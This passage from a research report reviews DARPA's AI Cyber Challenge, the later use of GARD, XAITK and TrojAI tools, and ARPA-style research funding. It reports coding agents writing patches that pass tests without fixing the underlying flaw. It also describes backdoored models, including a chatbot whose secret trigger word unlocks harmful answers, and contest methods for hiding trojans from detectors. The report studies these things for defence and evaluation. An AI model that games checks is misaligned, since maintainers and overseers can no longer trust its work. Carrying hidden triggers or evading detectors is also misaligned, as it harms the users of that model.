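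The detector would still need careful handling. With the cutoff set to wrongly flag 5% of human-written texts, an agency that screened 10,000 human-written articles would wrongly flag about 500 of them. At that setting, the detector caught 89% of the AI-written texts in the unfamiliar set, compared with 53% for the neural network.

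## What did the AI Cyber Challenge achieve?

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 to test whether AI could find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems largely succeeded, together finding 54 of 63 planted flaws and patching 43. General-purpose AI models have since become far better at finding flaws, but repairing them correctly, which the contest rewarded more, is still hard. AIxCC used language models to fix other software, whereas most of BENGAL studied the models' own faults.

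### The contest

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Its teams built the first fully automatic cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair software vulnerabilities. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the technical report of the team that won AIxCC, those earlier systems worked on simplified programs in a controlled testbed. AIxCC used real open-source projects that hospitals, utilities and other essential services depend on, and its teams could use language models.

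DARPA partnered with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which committed $20 million to prizes and to helping teams put their technology into use, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated access to their models. A semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 entrants to seven, and DARPA awarded each finalist $2 million. A year later, the top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

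Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. They had the organizers' data and the code of all seven systems. They were not entirely independent, since some of them had competed, others had worked for the organizer, and the winning team gave money to the study.

The organizers planted flaws in projects such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic. Most of the flaws resembled historical ones but were new, so a model could not have memorized them from its training data. In 16 challenges, a system had to search a whole project, which could have millions of lines of code. In the other 32, it had to check a developer's proposed changes. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw, and teams could score on them only by finding real ones. The systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help, and each team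 could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

Teams earned points for four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch: a fix that leaves the rest of the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether another tool's warning is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle: a report that links the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

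Patches were worth more than proofs because they save developers more work. An immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. The organizers also reduced a team's points on a challenge if many of its submissions there were wrong. The examples that Zhang and colleagues give fit this formula, where r is the share of submissions that were correct:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

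Suppose a team earns 8 points with a fast proof and a fast patch, but half of its submissions on that challenge are wrong. The accuracy multiplier is about 0.94, so the team keeps 7.5 points. At 90% accuracy, it would lose almost nothing. This scoring encouraged teams to try risky ideas, though a volunteer who has to read the patches would probably tolerate fewer wrong ones.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

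A cyber reasoning system combines automated testing, program analysis and language models. To test a program that opens medical images, for example, the system uses an automated tester called a fuzzer, which feeds the program huge numbers of slightly altered image files and detects crashes. Fuzzing is fast, but the program rejects most of the altered files immediately because they are no longer valid images.

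Program analysis examines the code, for instance to trace which parts of the program handle data from a file. A language model can infer from the same code what files the program will accept and write a short script to generate them. The fuzzer then starts from those files and reaches parts of the program that random changes would rarely reach. The model can also flag suspicious code for the other tools to test.

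Once a file crashes the program, the system has proof of a flaw. A language model reads the crash report and the relevant code and proposes a patch. The system rebuilds the program, checks that the file no longer crashes it, and runs the project's own tests to make sure everything else still works. If a check fails, the model tries again with the details of the failure. The system also has to recognize duplicate crashes, because a single flaw can cause thousands of them.

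Proof that a flaw is real protects developers from false alarms. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that curl stopped paying outsiders for finding flaws after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers with unconfirmed claims. A report takes much less work to check when it includes a tested patch and a file that makes the program crash.

### Seven designs and one that kept running

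The finalists disagreed about how much to trust language models. The scores and accuracy figures below come from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, AIxCC's program manager, presented at the end of the final.

| Team | Design | Score | Correct submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many independent tools for finding flaws, plus eight patching agents | 392.8 | 91% |
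| Trail of Bits | Fixed workflows, with mid-priced language models only where older tools fell short | 219.4 | 89% |
| Theori | Language-model agents in charge of most steps | 210.7 | 44% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | A simple framework with 23 language-model strategies | 153.7 | 54% |
| Shellphish | 53 components, with the widest range of techniques | 135.9 | 95% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly fuzzing, with language models in a supporting role | 105.0 | 89% |
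| Lacrosse | Fuzzers and several language models under one task manager | 9.6 | 43% |

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gap in scores came from whether a system kept running, so the scores are weak evidence that combining many tools is the best design. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but almost stopped scoring partway through, probably because a Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. After Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory, the system produced only proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for proofs but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches. Even Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge from one Java project without anyone noticing.

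Accuracy also affected the rankings. Theori lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions, and without any penalties it would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits, whose prize was $1.5 million larger.

Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on the flaws in a laboratory to see how hard they were. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, patched 33 when given a proof of each flaw and a model that had been available during the contest. The researchers concluded that a system applying such basic techniques reliably could have finished in the top three. Rewarding reliability is fair because users need it, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which design is best.

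The more advanced techniques helped with both finding and patching flaws. Ordinary fuzzing missed 22 of the 54 flaws that the finalists found, and Zhang and colleagues give language models most of the credit for finding these. Models were particularly useful when the system only had to check recent changes, and when a program accepted only inputs with a complicated structure. They helped most with Java, where fuzzing alone found only 4 of 23 flaws, compared with 30 of 40 in C. Neither Claude Code nor a simpler patching agent could fix 16 of the 43 patched flaws.

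However, older methods remained essential. Team Atlanta reported that AI alone was not enough and that the team had invested heavily in extending traditional tools. In the final, the teams together spent $359,000 on computing and language models, of which only $82,000 went to the models.

### What the published numbers mean

DARPA has published two sets of percentages. In Carney's slides, the teams found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The organizers later recounted the planted flaws and got 63, so DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86% found and 68% patched. The announcement also mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams had identified. That share is 80% (43 of 54).

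| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The biggest improvement was in finding flaws. Better models and another year of engineering probably explain much of it, but the rules also changed. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself to get credit for patching it, which disadvantaged teams that were better at patching. In the final, organizers tested each patch against the proofs from every team. Teams could also manage their own cloud computing instead of working in a restricted environment.

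These totals combine all the teams' results, so any single system, even the winning one, would probably find fewer than 86% of such flaws.

Finding the 18 real flaws, which nobody had planted, was more impressive than finding the planted ones. Twelve were in Java projects and six in C, and maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. Teams supplied patches for 11 of the 18, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. The organizers had probably confirmed more flaws by then, since they were still reporting them to maintainers when DARPA announced the results.

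The figure of about $152 is the cost per successful task, meaning a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle. A team that fully dealt with one flaw therefore completed several tasks, and other teams could score for the same flaw. Dividing the $359,000 by the 54 flaws that teams patched (43 planted and 11 real) gives about $6,600 per flaw. DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw. The $6,600 is fairer for that comparison, although it is somewhat too high for a single system because the seven teams often repeated each other's work. Neither figure includes two years of engineering or the $22.5 million in prizes from the semifinal and final.

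### Patches that pass every test

A patch can pass all the automatic checks and still be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory test, experts read the patches and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing patches (38%) and 26 of the simpler agent's 57 (46%). Some of these patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. For example, if a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent might limit the number of repetitions instead of correcting the error that kept the loop going. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures.

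The top two finalists did better, but about 16% of the winner's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were still wrong. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several proofs, fuzz the patched program, or have a language model criticize the patch.

### The follow-on phase

DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on real software, with up to $200,000 for each team. Carney said in The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) that teams had to show they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects.

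When this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA had awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million, which works out to $10,000 per flaw. Cybersecurity Dive describes $10,000 as the maximum per project, so either several teams earned money on the same projects or DARPA in practice paid by the flaw. The teams have found and patched more flaws since then, but DARPA has given no new total.

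The 83 flaws are better evidence of usefulness than the planted ones, but the teams' own experts were running the systems. DARPA required all seven finalists to release their code, but more than six months after the final, Chin and colleagues found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". Most had been built for cloud infrastructure that the organizers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not be used on a new project without that infrastructure.

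"Largely unusable" is a little harsh, since three teams had released standalone versions by then and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally. Chin and colleagues, who are mostly from Team Atlanta's own university, also built a shared framework to address the problem. It runs on one machine and caps spending on language models. After they moved Team Atlanta's system onto it, the system found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects.

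Since the contest, Theori has developed a commercial system called Xint. In September 2026, DARPA chose Xint.io to look for flaws in messaging apps that the armed forces use (Business Wire, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications*, 2026).

### Frontier models in 2026

General-purpose models soon found many more flaws. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found decades-old flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that UK government departments had used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws by June.

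In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automatic system that, in a single run, confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and generated patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the model, which OpenAI has not released, cost about $1,280 per flaw. The system also built working attacks, so such systems could help attackers as well as defenders.

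Teams in AIxCC's final spent about $1,500 on language models for each flaw they patched, so the price has hardly changed, but the flaws are very different. Most of the contest's flaws were planted, and basic tools could handle around half of them, whereas OpenAI's were real and in some of the most closely examined code in the world. The number of flaws is only a rough measure of the benefit. TechSpot reported in September 2026 that AI tools had caught most of the bugs in recent Linux releases, but that the vast majority of documented flaws were minor or affected obsolete parts of the system.

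Repair has improved less clearly. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws for *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Few of either model's patches closed every known line of attack without harming the program. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that let the patch pass the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. Zhang and colleagues saw much the same errors in older models. Six hard cases can't establish a general failure rate, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but passing the tests is still not enough to show that a flaw is fixed.

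Trail of Bits, the contest's runner-up, now works with OpenAI on a project that repairs open-source software. In the first week, its engineers and the model GPT-5.5-Cyber found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and submitted 64 sets of changes, 37 of which maintainers had already accepted, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Given a narrow goal without instructions for reaching it, the model built a complete fuzzing setup in under a day, which the company estimated would take one of its specialists two to three weeks. Trail of Bits concluded that finding bugs is now the easy part, and that most of the work is confirming them, judging their severity and writing patches that maintainers will accept. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, frontier models still produce many false positives, so engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before sending it to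 a maintainer.

### What the contest added

AIxCC did not create the language models its systems relied on. About 94% of the finalists' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and only one team used an open model it had adapted itself. Both companies would have kept improving their models without DARPA, and the results of 2026 suggest that much of the contest's lead would have been temporary.

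AIxCC's more lasting contribution is probably the software around the model, which runs many investigations at once, requires proof, tests patches and removes duplicates. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, argued in 2026 that general coding agents still need a system like this, because an agent pursues one idea at a time and loses information when it works through a large project. OpenAI's Linux system also has separate stages for finding, confirming and patching flaws, though that doesn't show that OpenAI borrowed from AIxCC. Unlike OpenAI's private model, the finalists' code is available for anyone to study and reuse.

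Several finalists go further and claim that their tools are a much cheaper alternative to frontier models. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model and learn little. The finalists have an obvious interest in making this claim, and their own systems also run on commercial models. Chin and colleagues note that a single run can cost more than $1,000 an hour if nobody limits its spending. The saving therefore depends on how selectively a system uses the model. No published test compares a finalist's system with a late-2026 frontier model on the same code and budget.

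The contest did leave researchers with material for such a test. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by the winners, Team Atlanta, uses 63 crashes from the final to compare ten combinations of coding agents and newer models. The organizers have been releasing the challenges publicly, so researchers who reuse the flaws will need to check that a new model hasn't seen the answers.

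Researchers can't determine from the final how much each technique contributed. The organizers recorded data mainly to monitor and score the systems, so Zhang and colleagues often could not tell whether a team had missed a flaw because its method was weak or because its software had crashed. They recommend that organizers of future contests keep more detailed records and enter a simple system of their own for comparison.

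## How much of this research is still in use?

Some of this research is still in use, mostly as free software and test data that researchers and military testers can choose to use. The evidence is strongest for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which GARD expanded, and for TrojAI's collection of models with planted trojans. There is much less evidence that leading AI companies use these products, or that any rule requires them. The AI Cyber Challenge's finalists also released code that hardly anyone outside their teams could run.

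### A test for lasting research

A program's output has lasted if, after the program stops funding it, people still maintain it, use it, cite it in current work or are required to use it. A citation is weaker evidence than a rule, because it may be one line in a list of related work, while a rule could require every drone to pass a certain test. Maintenance can also be weak evidence, because someone may keep updating software that few people run.

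Software needs constant maintenance because it breaks when the programs it depends on change. A dataset needs only storage, but it becomes less useful as AI changes. For example, a traffic-sign classifier from 2020 has little in common with a chatbot from 2026. Evaluation methods and trained people can remain useful for longer than software or datasets. Adoption by agencies needs separate evidence, because a tool popular with doctoral students may never be used on a military test range.

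### Software from Explainable AI and GARD

DARPA's Explainable AI program ended in 2021, but Kitware still develops the Explainable AI Toolkit, which grew out of it. The toolkit's main package produces saliency maps for several kinds of image model. In *Xaitk-Saliency* (2024), Hu, Tunison and RichardWebster used the package to compare object detectors and to examine a model that recognizes the same person in different images.

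The XAITK toolkit no longer has DARPA funding but still depends on the Defense Department. Its documentation credits a new sponsor, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million CDAO contract to continue work on XAITK and a second toolkit, which tests robustness. Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation* describes an Army-sponsored project that builds on the same work to make AI explanations interactive.

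Few people outside government seem to use *xaitk-saliency*. Anaconda's page for the package shows that in about September 2025, three weeks after version 0.14.1 appeared there, each of its files had between 25 and 83 downloads. Many Python users install packages from PyPI instead, so the total is probably higher.

ART is far more popular. By June 2026 it had 1.9 million downloads, including 27,716 in the previous 30 days, according to pepy.tech's page for the *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* package. These figures include downloads by automated systems that reinstall the library whenever developers test their code, so the number of users is much smaller.

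ART's maintenance is less reassuring. In June 2026 the latest version was almost a year old and had a serious security flaw, which NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) had made public in May. The flaw is in a component that connects ART to Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. When the component loads a model for testing, it also runs any code hidden in the model's file. An attacker who can replace that file can therefore run code on the machine doing the test, which is a problem for a tool meant to examine models that might be unsafe. In July, Red Hat's *Bug 2476638 (CVE-2026-31229)* (2026) still listed the flaw as open, with no fixed version.

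### Adoption by military testers

The best evidence that this research has moved into practical use is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO program that supplies testing software to the whole Defense Department. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* explains that military programs have tended to build their own testing tools, which may not work together. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists ART, GARD's testbed Armory and the Explainable AI Toolkit among the tools available.

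JATIC also has its own adaptation of ART, called HEART. According to JATIC's *Introduction to HEART*, HEART packages a selection of ART's methods to work with other JATIC tools, and includes guides and an app for testers who do little programming. This is stronger evidence of use than a download count, because someone has adapted a research tool for testers' work.

The Pentagon's operational test office showed interest in May 2022, when it posted DARPA's summary of GARD and its tools on its website. In July 2026, CDAO's guidance for testers still listed JATIC under "Resources and Links," as a suggestion. A military system that the Pentagon repaired or rejected because of these tools would be much better evidence of their value.

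JATIC's future is also unclear. Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. It is too early to know how the change will affect testing.

### TrojAI's models

TrojAI left behind 19,264 models from its official rounds. The evaluators also had 28,235 spares, which NIST released in May 2025. Some were extras, while others were inaccurate or had trojans that worked too rarely. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) warns users not to consider the spares high quality, but TrojAI's evaluators used some of the rejected models to study whether detectors could find weakly planted trojans.

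NIST also tried to keep the detectors useful after a round ended. To get an official score, a team's software had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of similar models. Retraining would probably not be enough for a new type of model, though, because the detectors transferred poorly.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Trojan detection, the problem TrojAI worked on, reached more of the AI safety field through the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) credit TrojAI with exploring many kinds of model and task. They wanted to know how hard trojans are to detect when the attacker tries to hide them. They also saw trojan detection as part of the broader safety problem of finding hidden behavior in neural networks.

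CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) lists a $50,000 reward and a schedule running from July to October. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy provided the prize money. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted a total of 1,210 entries.

The organizers trained thousands of small image classifiers. To hide the trojans, they retrained clean networks while penalizing changes that made them look different from other clean networks. They also trained each network to ignore patterns that only resembled its trigger, which makes it harder for an inspector to find the trigger by gradually improving a guess.

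Contestants could try to detect the trojans, predict which class a trojan made the model choose, or locate the trigger. In a fourth task, they played the attacker and planted trojans that standard detectors would miss. The organizers then used one of the best hiding methods to build 1,000 new networks for a final round of detection, half of them with trojans. These were the results:

| Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
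|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trojans | ROC-AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Predict the trojan's class | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Hide trojans | Detectors' ROC-AUC (lower is better) | 0.739 | 0.493 |
| Detect trojans in the final round | ROC-AUC | 0.603 | 1.00 |

Overlap is the area the predicted and true triggers share, divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 50 pixels and they share 22, the overlap is 22/78, or about 28%, close to the winner's score. An inspector with that result would know roughly where the trigger goes but not its exact shape.

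The scoring of the hiding task was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing a detector's ROC-AUC below 0.5. Such a detector ranks models backward but is still informative, since reversing its ranking turns an ROC-AUC of 0.3 into 0.7. Even allowing for this, the winning methods hid trojans better than the organizers' own. They also made one detector no better than guessing, although it had trained on examples of the same trojans.

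In the final round, the three standard detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60, but two teams ranked every poisoned network above every clean one. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan can evade all existing detectors and still be vulnerable to a new one.

This is good news for defenders, but the conditions helped them. The networks in the final round only recognized handwritten digits, and contestants in the main detection task had 1,000 labeled networks to learn from. An agency that buys one model from a supplier has no comparable set of labeled networks.

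Some of the competition's people and methods came directly from TrojAI. Di Tang and Zihao Wang of Indiana University worked on both, and Tang won the hiding task and shared first place in the final round. A team from Purdue and Rutgers came second in two tasks, partly by using K-Arm, Purdue's method for speeding up trigger searches. But a team from Exness, a trading company, won the main detection task. The Exness team summarized each layer's weights with simple statistics, much as TrojAI's weight analysis does.

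Two 2024 competitions at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, extended work on the problem. Reese and colleagues describe both in TrojAI's final report.

One competition tested whether people could understand a reconstructed trigger. The organizers planted 16 trojans in an image model, then showed the contestants' reconstructions to 100 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. TrojAI's evaluators entered a method that reconstructs a trigger, writes a caption for it and uses an image generator to make it clearer. Their entry had the second-highest average score and did well on objects pasted into an image, such as a clownfish, which 92% of people recognized. Only 5% recognized elephant skin, a trigger that changed the style of the image.

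The other competition, at ETH Zurich, was about chatbots. Its organizers reversed some of the preferences used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a secret word at the end of a prompt made the model give harmful answers. One model refused a request for help robbing a bank but agreed when the word was added. TrojAI's evaluators later studied this model, so the program also drew on competitions that came after it.

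### A "massive scientific impact"?

As TrojAI was ending, its last program manager, Kristopher Reese, claimed in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that the program's teams had produced more than 150 publications and that its data had become something of a standard in research on poisoning attacks. He gave the example of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center outside the program, which had used the data to develop a kind of firewall for agents that learn by trial and error.

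The final report, by Reese and colleagues, is more modest. They acknowledge that they engaged outside researchers less than they had hoped, but add that researchers around the world have used the datasets. The two accounts are compatible because an outsider can download the models without entering the leaderboard or contacting the program.

Even so, "massive" seems too strong. The 150 publications show how much the program's own teams wrote, but they are weak evidence of influence on anyone else. The Turing Institute's work and the Trojan Detection Challenge are better evidence, because outsiders chose to take up the problem. They suggest that TrojAI influenced a specialized field. Its influence on how organizations buy or approve AI is much harder to see. Reese hoped the next steps would be an independent body to test models before agencies bought them and a commercial "antivirus" for models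 already in use.

### Verification, triage and software repair

The field that Assured Autonomy supported is still active, and its main annual contest for verification tools is growing. However, many groups contribute to that progress, and DARPA still helps fund it. The contest is therefore only indirect evidence that Assured Autonomy's own tools have lasted, and it doesn't show that any vehicle in service relies on those tools.

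DARPA has complained that the military is slow to adopt formal verification. At a demonstration day covered in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025), Kathleen Fisher, director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described a "learned helplessness" about software flaws. She said the Defense Department waits for an attack and then pays billions of dollars for repairs.

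One older program that DARPA cites as evidence for formal methods, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, applied them to the software of a small drone and an autonomous Boeing helicopter. In 2017, a team of hackers tried to break into the helicopter's systems and failed. By 2025, some of DARPA's tools had reached official military programs, but adoption was still limited. DARPA has since worked on making formal methods easier to use, so the military's attitude was probably not the only obstacle.

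Those tools verify ordinary software, which is easier than verifying a neural network. If the military was slow to adopt them after such a clear success, it will probably take longer to adopt Assured Autonomy's narrower proofs.

Research under In the Moment and BENGAL was still under way in 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it will stay in use. Kitware has released its In the Moment software as open source, but the software will last only if someone maintains it after DARPA's funding ends.

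The AI Cyber Challenge's follow-on phase ended only in March 2026, but researchers have already reused the contest's test data, and at least one of its systems still runs.

### NIST and the leading AI companies

NIST, which ran TrojAI's tests, launched a broader program for evaluating AI in July 2026. Like TrojAI, the new program tests models on sealed data, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The similar design doesn't prove a connection, because NIST was running blind tests of technologies such as speech recognition long before TrojAI, though TrojAI may have given it useful experience.

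There is less evidence that frontier AI companies use this research. Google researchers helped create GARD's teaching materials, and Trail of Bits, the AI Cyber Challenge's runner-up, now works with OpenAI. Neither fact shows that a company runs GARD's or TrojAI's tests on its newest models. Companies don't publish all their internal tests, so some may run GARD's or TrojAI's privately.

TrojAI's detectors would be a poor fit for frontier models. The program tested them only on much smaller models, and Reese and colleagues list frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that still need work. Developers do study hidden behavior in their own models, but that doesn't show that they use TrojAI's tools.

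### What would have happened without the programs?

ART would almost certainly exist without DARPA, because IBM had already built it. GARD "made it better," as Draper put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. IBM transferred the library to the Linux Foundation in July 2020, early in the program, and PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.18* credits DARPA with only part of the library's funding. But GARD created Armory itself, to compare other people's defenses. Academics usually get more credit for inventing a defense than for building a testbed, so they would have had less reason to make one.

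Research on trojans would also have continued. Mazeika and colleagues trace the first attacks to between 2013 and 2017, and two of the three detectors they used as baselines date from 2019, before TrojAI's research began. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, also supported the topic through its prize.

The scale of TrojAI's tests would have been harder to replace. The Trojan Detection Challenge's networks took up just over 60 gigabytes and were all image classifiers. TrojAI's official models took up about 3,260 gigabytes and included language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents. A $50,000 prize could attract good ideas for finding trojans but couldn't have paid for years of building models to test them on.

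The researchers' skills are probably the hardest output to assess. Kitware, which worked on the Explainable AI Toolkit, now attacks battlefield AI for SABER and tests theories about AI models for AIQ. That experience is valuable, but DARPA is still paying for it. A better example of skills spreading is the researchers who moved from labeling the units of image models to studying how language models store facts, although they had several funders.

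## How does the program-manager model shape safety research?

The program-manager model lets one official put millions of dollars into a safety problem before most experts agree that it matters. Studies of a similar agency for energy research suggest that such officials choose projects about as well as outside reviewers do, at least judging by early results. But the model also ties research to a manager's term, an end date and a set of test scores. In one TrojAI test round, all the research teams' detectors did badly on large language models, and the teams finished their work about two months after that round began.

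### Betting on one person's judgment

AI safety research often looks speculative when first proposed. According to Reese and colleagues, research on backdoors was in its infancy in 2018, when IARPA was planning TrojAI. A grant panel would have found few specialists to consult, and applicants would have had few results to show. A program manager, by contrast, needs to convince only the agency's leaders, and can then pay several teams at once and build test data that no single team could afford.

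TrojAI made a small research field much larger and gave it a common test. Other researchers had already published the first attacks and some of the first detectors, so TrojAI does not quite support the claim, sometimes made by supporters of the program-manager model, that one informed person can start a research field.

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), by Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, argues that the program-manager model works best for young technologies with a clear mission, in areas where existing funders and markets leave good ideas unexplored. Much of AI safety fits that description, but it often lacks an agreed way to measure success, which a program manager needs to run a program.

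### What studies of ARPA-E found

Most research on DARPA relies on interviews and case studies. The best quantitative evidence comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which Congress modeled on DARPA and first funded in 2009. ARPA-E asks outside experts to score every full proposal, but its program directors can ignore the scores. Researchers can therefore compare what the directors funded with what the reviewers would have funded.

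*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares program directors' funding choices with reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Each proposal had an average of three reviews, with scores from 1 to 5. Goldstein and Kearney assumed that a traditional panel would have funded the same number of proposals in each program, choosing those with the highest average scores. They called a project "promoted" if a director funded it despite a score below that cutoff. Of 165 completed projects, which cost $393 million in total, 55% were promoted.

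The directors gave the reviewers' scores some weight. An extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of funding by about 19 percentage points, less than half the effect it would have had if ARPA-E had funded the top-scoring proposals. Directors also tended to favor proposals that divided the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with scores of 4, 3 and 2 was about 14 percentage points more likely to be funded than one with three scores of 3, though the averages are equal. This estimate became less certain when they left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. A related result held up better. Directors liked proposals that at least one reviewer rated very highly, and a low rating from another reviewer didn't deter them.

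Promoted projects went on to do as well on average as the others, measured by publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment. By the end of the study, 75% of all projects had achieved at least one of these and 8% had achieved all three.

This is good evidence that overruling reviewers did no obvious harm, but weaker evidence that the directors had special insight. Goldstein and Kearney could not observe how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have turned out. The result would also look much the same if review scores said little about a project's prospects, in which case a lottery among feasible proposals might have done just as well. The study covers only early results, and its authors call their measures highly imperfect. (Kearney also discloses that he invests through a firm that supports some companies with ARPA-E funding.)

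Two other comparisons favor ARPA-E more clearly. A 2017 study by Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti, summarized by the technology policy institute ITIF (2018), found that ARPA-E projects were five times as likely to produce both a patent and a publication as projects from the Energy Department's other research programs. UMass Amherst's *New research shows success from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA-E)* reports that startups with ARPA-E funding in 2010 patented at twice the rate of similar firms, while startups with other government funding had no such advantage. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, ARPA-E objected that this study left out startups that grew from university research the agency had sponsored. ARPA-E did not award its funding at random, so part of the difference in both studies may come from its choosing applicants who were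 likely to patent anyway.

Applying these results to safety research is also risky, because a defense for an AI model can look successful until someone attacks it properly, while a battery's energy storage can be measured directly. In 2020, researchers broke 13 published defenses, all of which would have counted as successes by a measure based on publications.

### Sealed tests and changes of direction

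Independent testing is a more important advantage for safety research than bold project selection. Purdue's BAIT detector did almost perfectly in its developers' own tests, but every team's detectors did badly in TrojAI's October 2024 round. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the evaluators had made the trojans subtler, but an independent evaluator's job is to choose harder cases, and few developers would choose cases that defeat their own method. Sealed tests also let TrojAI's evaluators use kinds of trigger that the teams had never seen. An ordinary research grant rarely pays for a second group to run such tests.

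The other advantage is that a manager can change a project while it is running. *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), an earlier paper by Goldstein and Kearney, describes how ARPA-E's staff can abandon, shrink or expand a project. The staff seem to have been fairly generous. In the 2024 study, the average project grew from 2.2 to 2.7 years and from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

TrojAI also changed a good deal. Its original goal was only to build trojan detectors, and Cordell, a reporter for FedScoop, described a draft plan for one year of research with an option for a second. But IARPA extended the program in 2022, adding more kinds of AI and research on removing trojans. Reese and colleagues cite the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that removal could be practical and might avoid some of the difficulty of detecting every trojan.

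The program was slower to take up large language models. It could start only after February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, among the first such models whose weights researchers could obtain. The first test round on large language models came 14 months later, which is quick for a government program, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the meantime.

### Jason Matheny, Jeff Alstott and the origins of TrojAI

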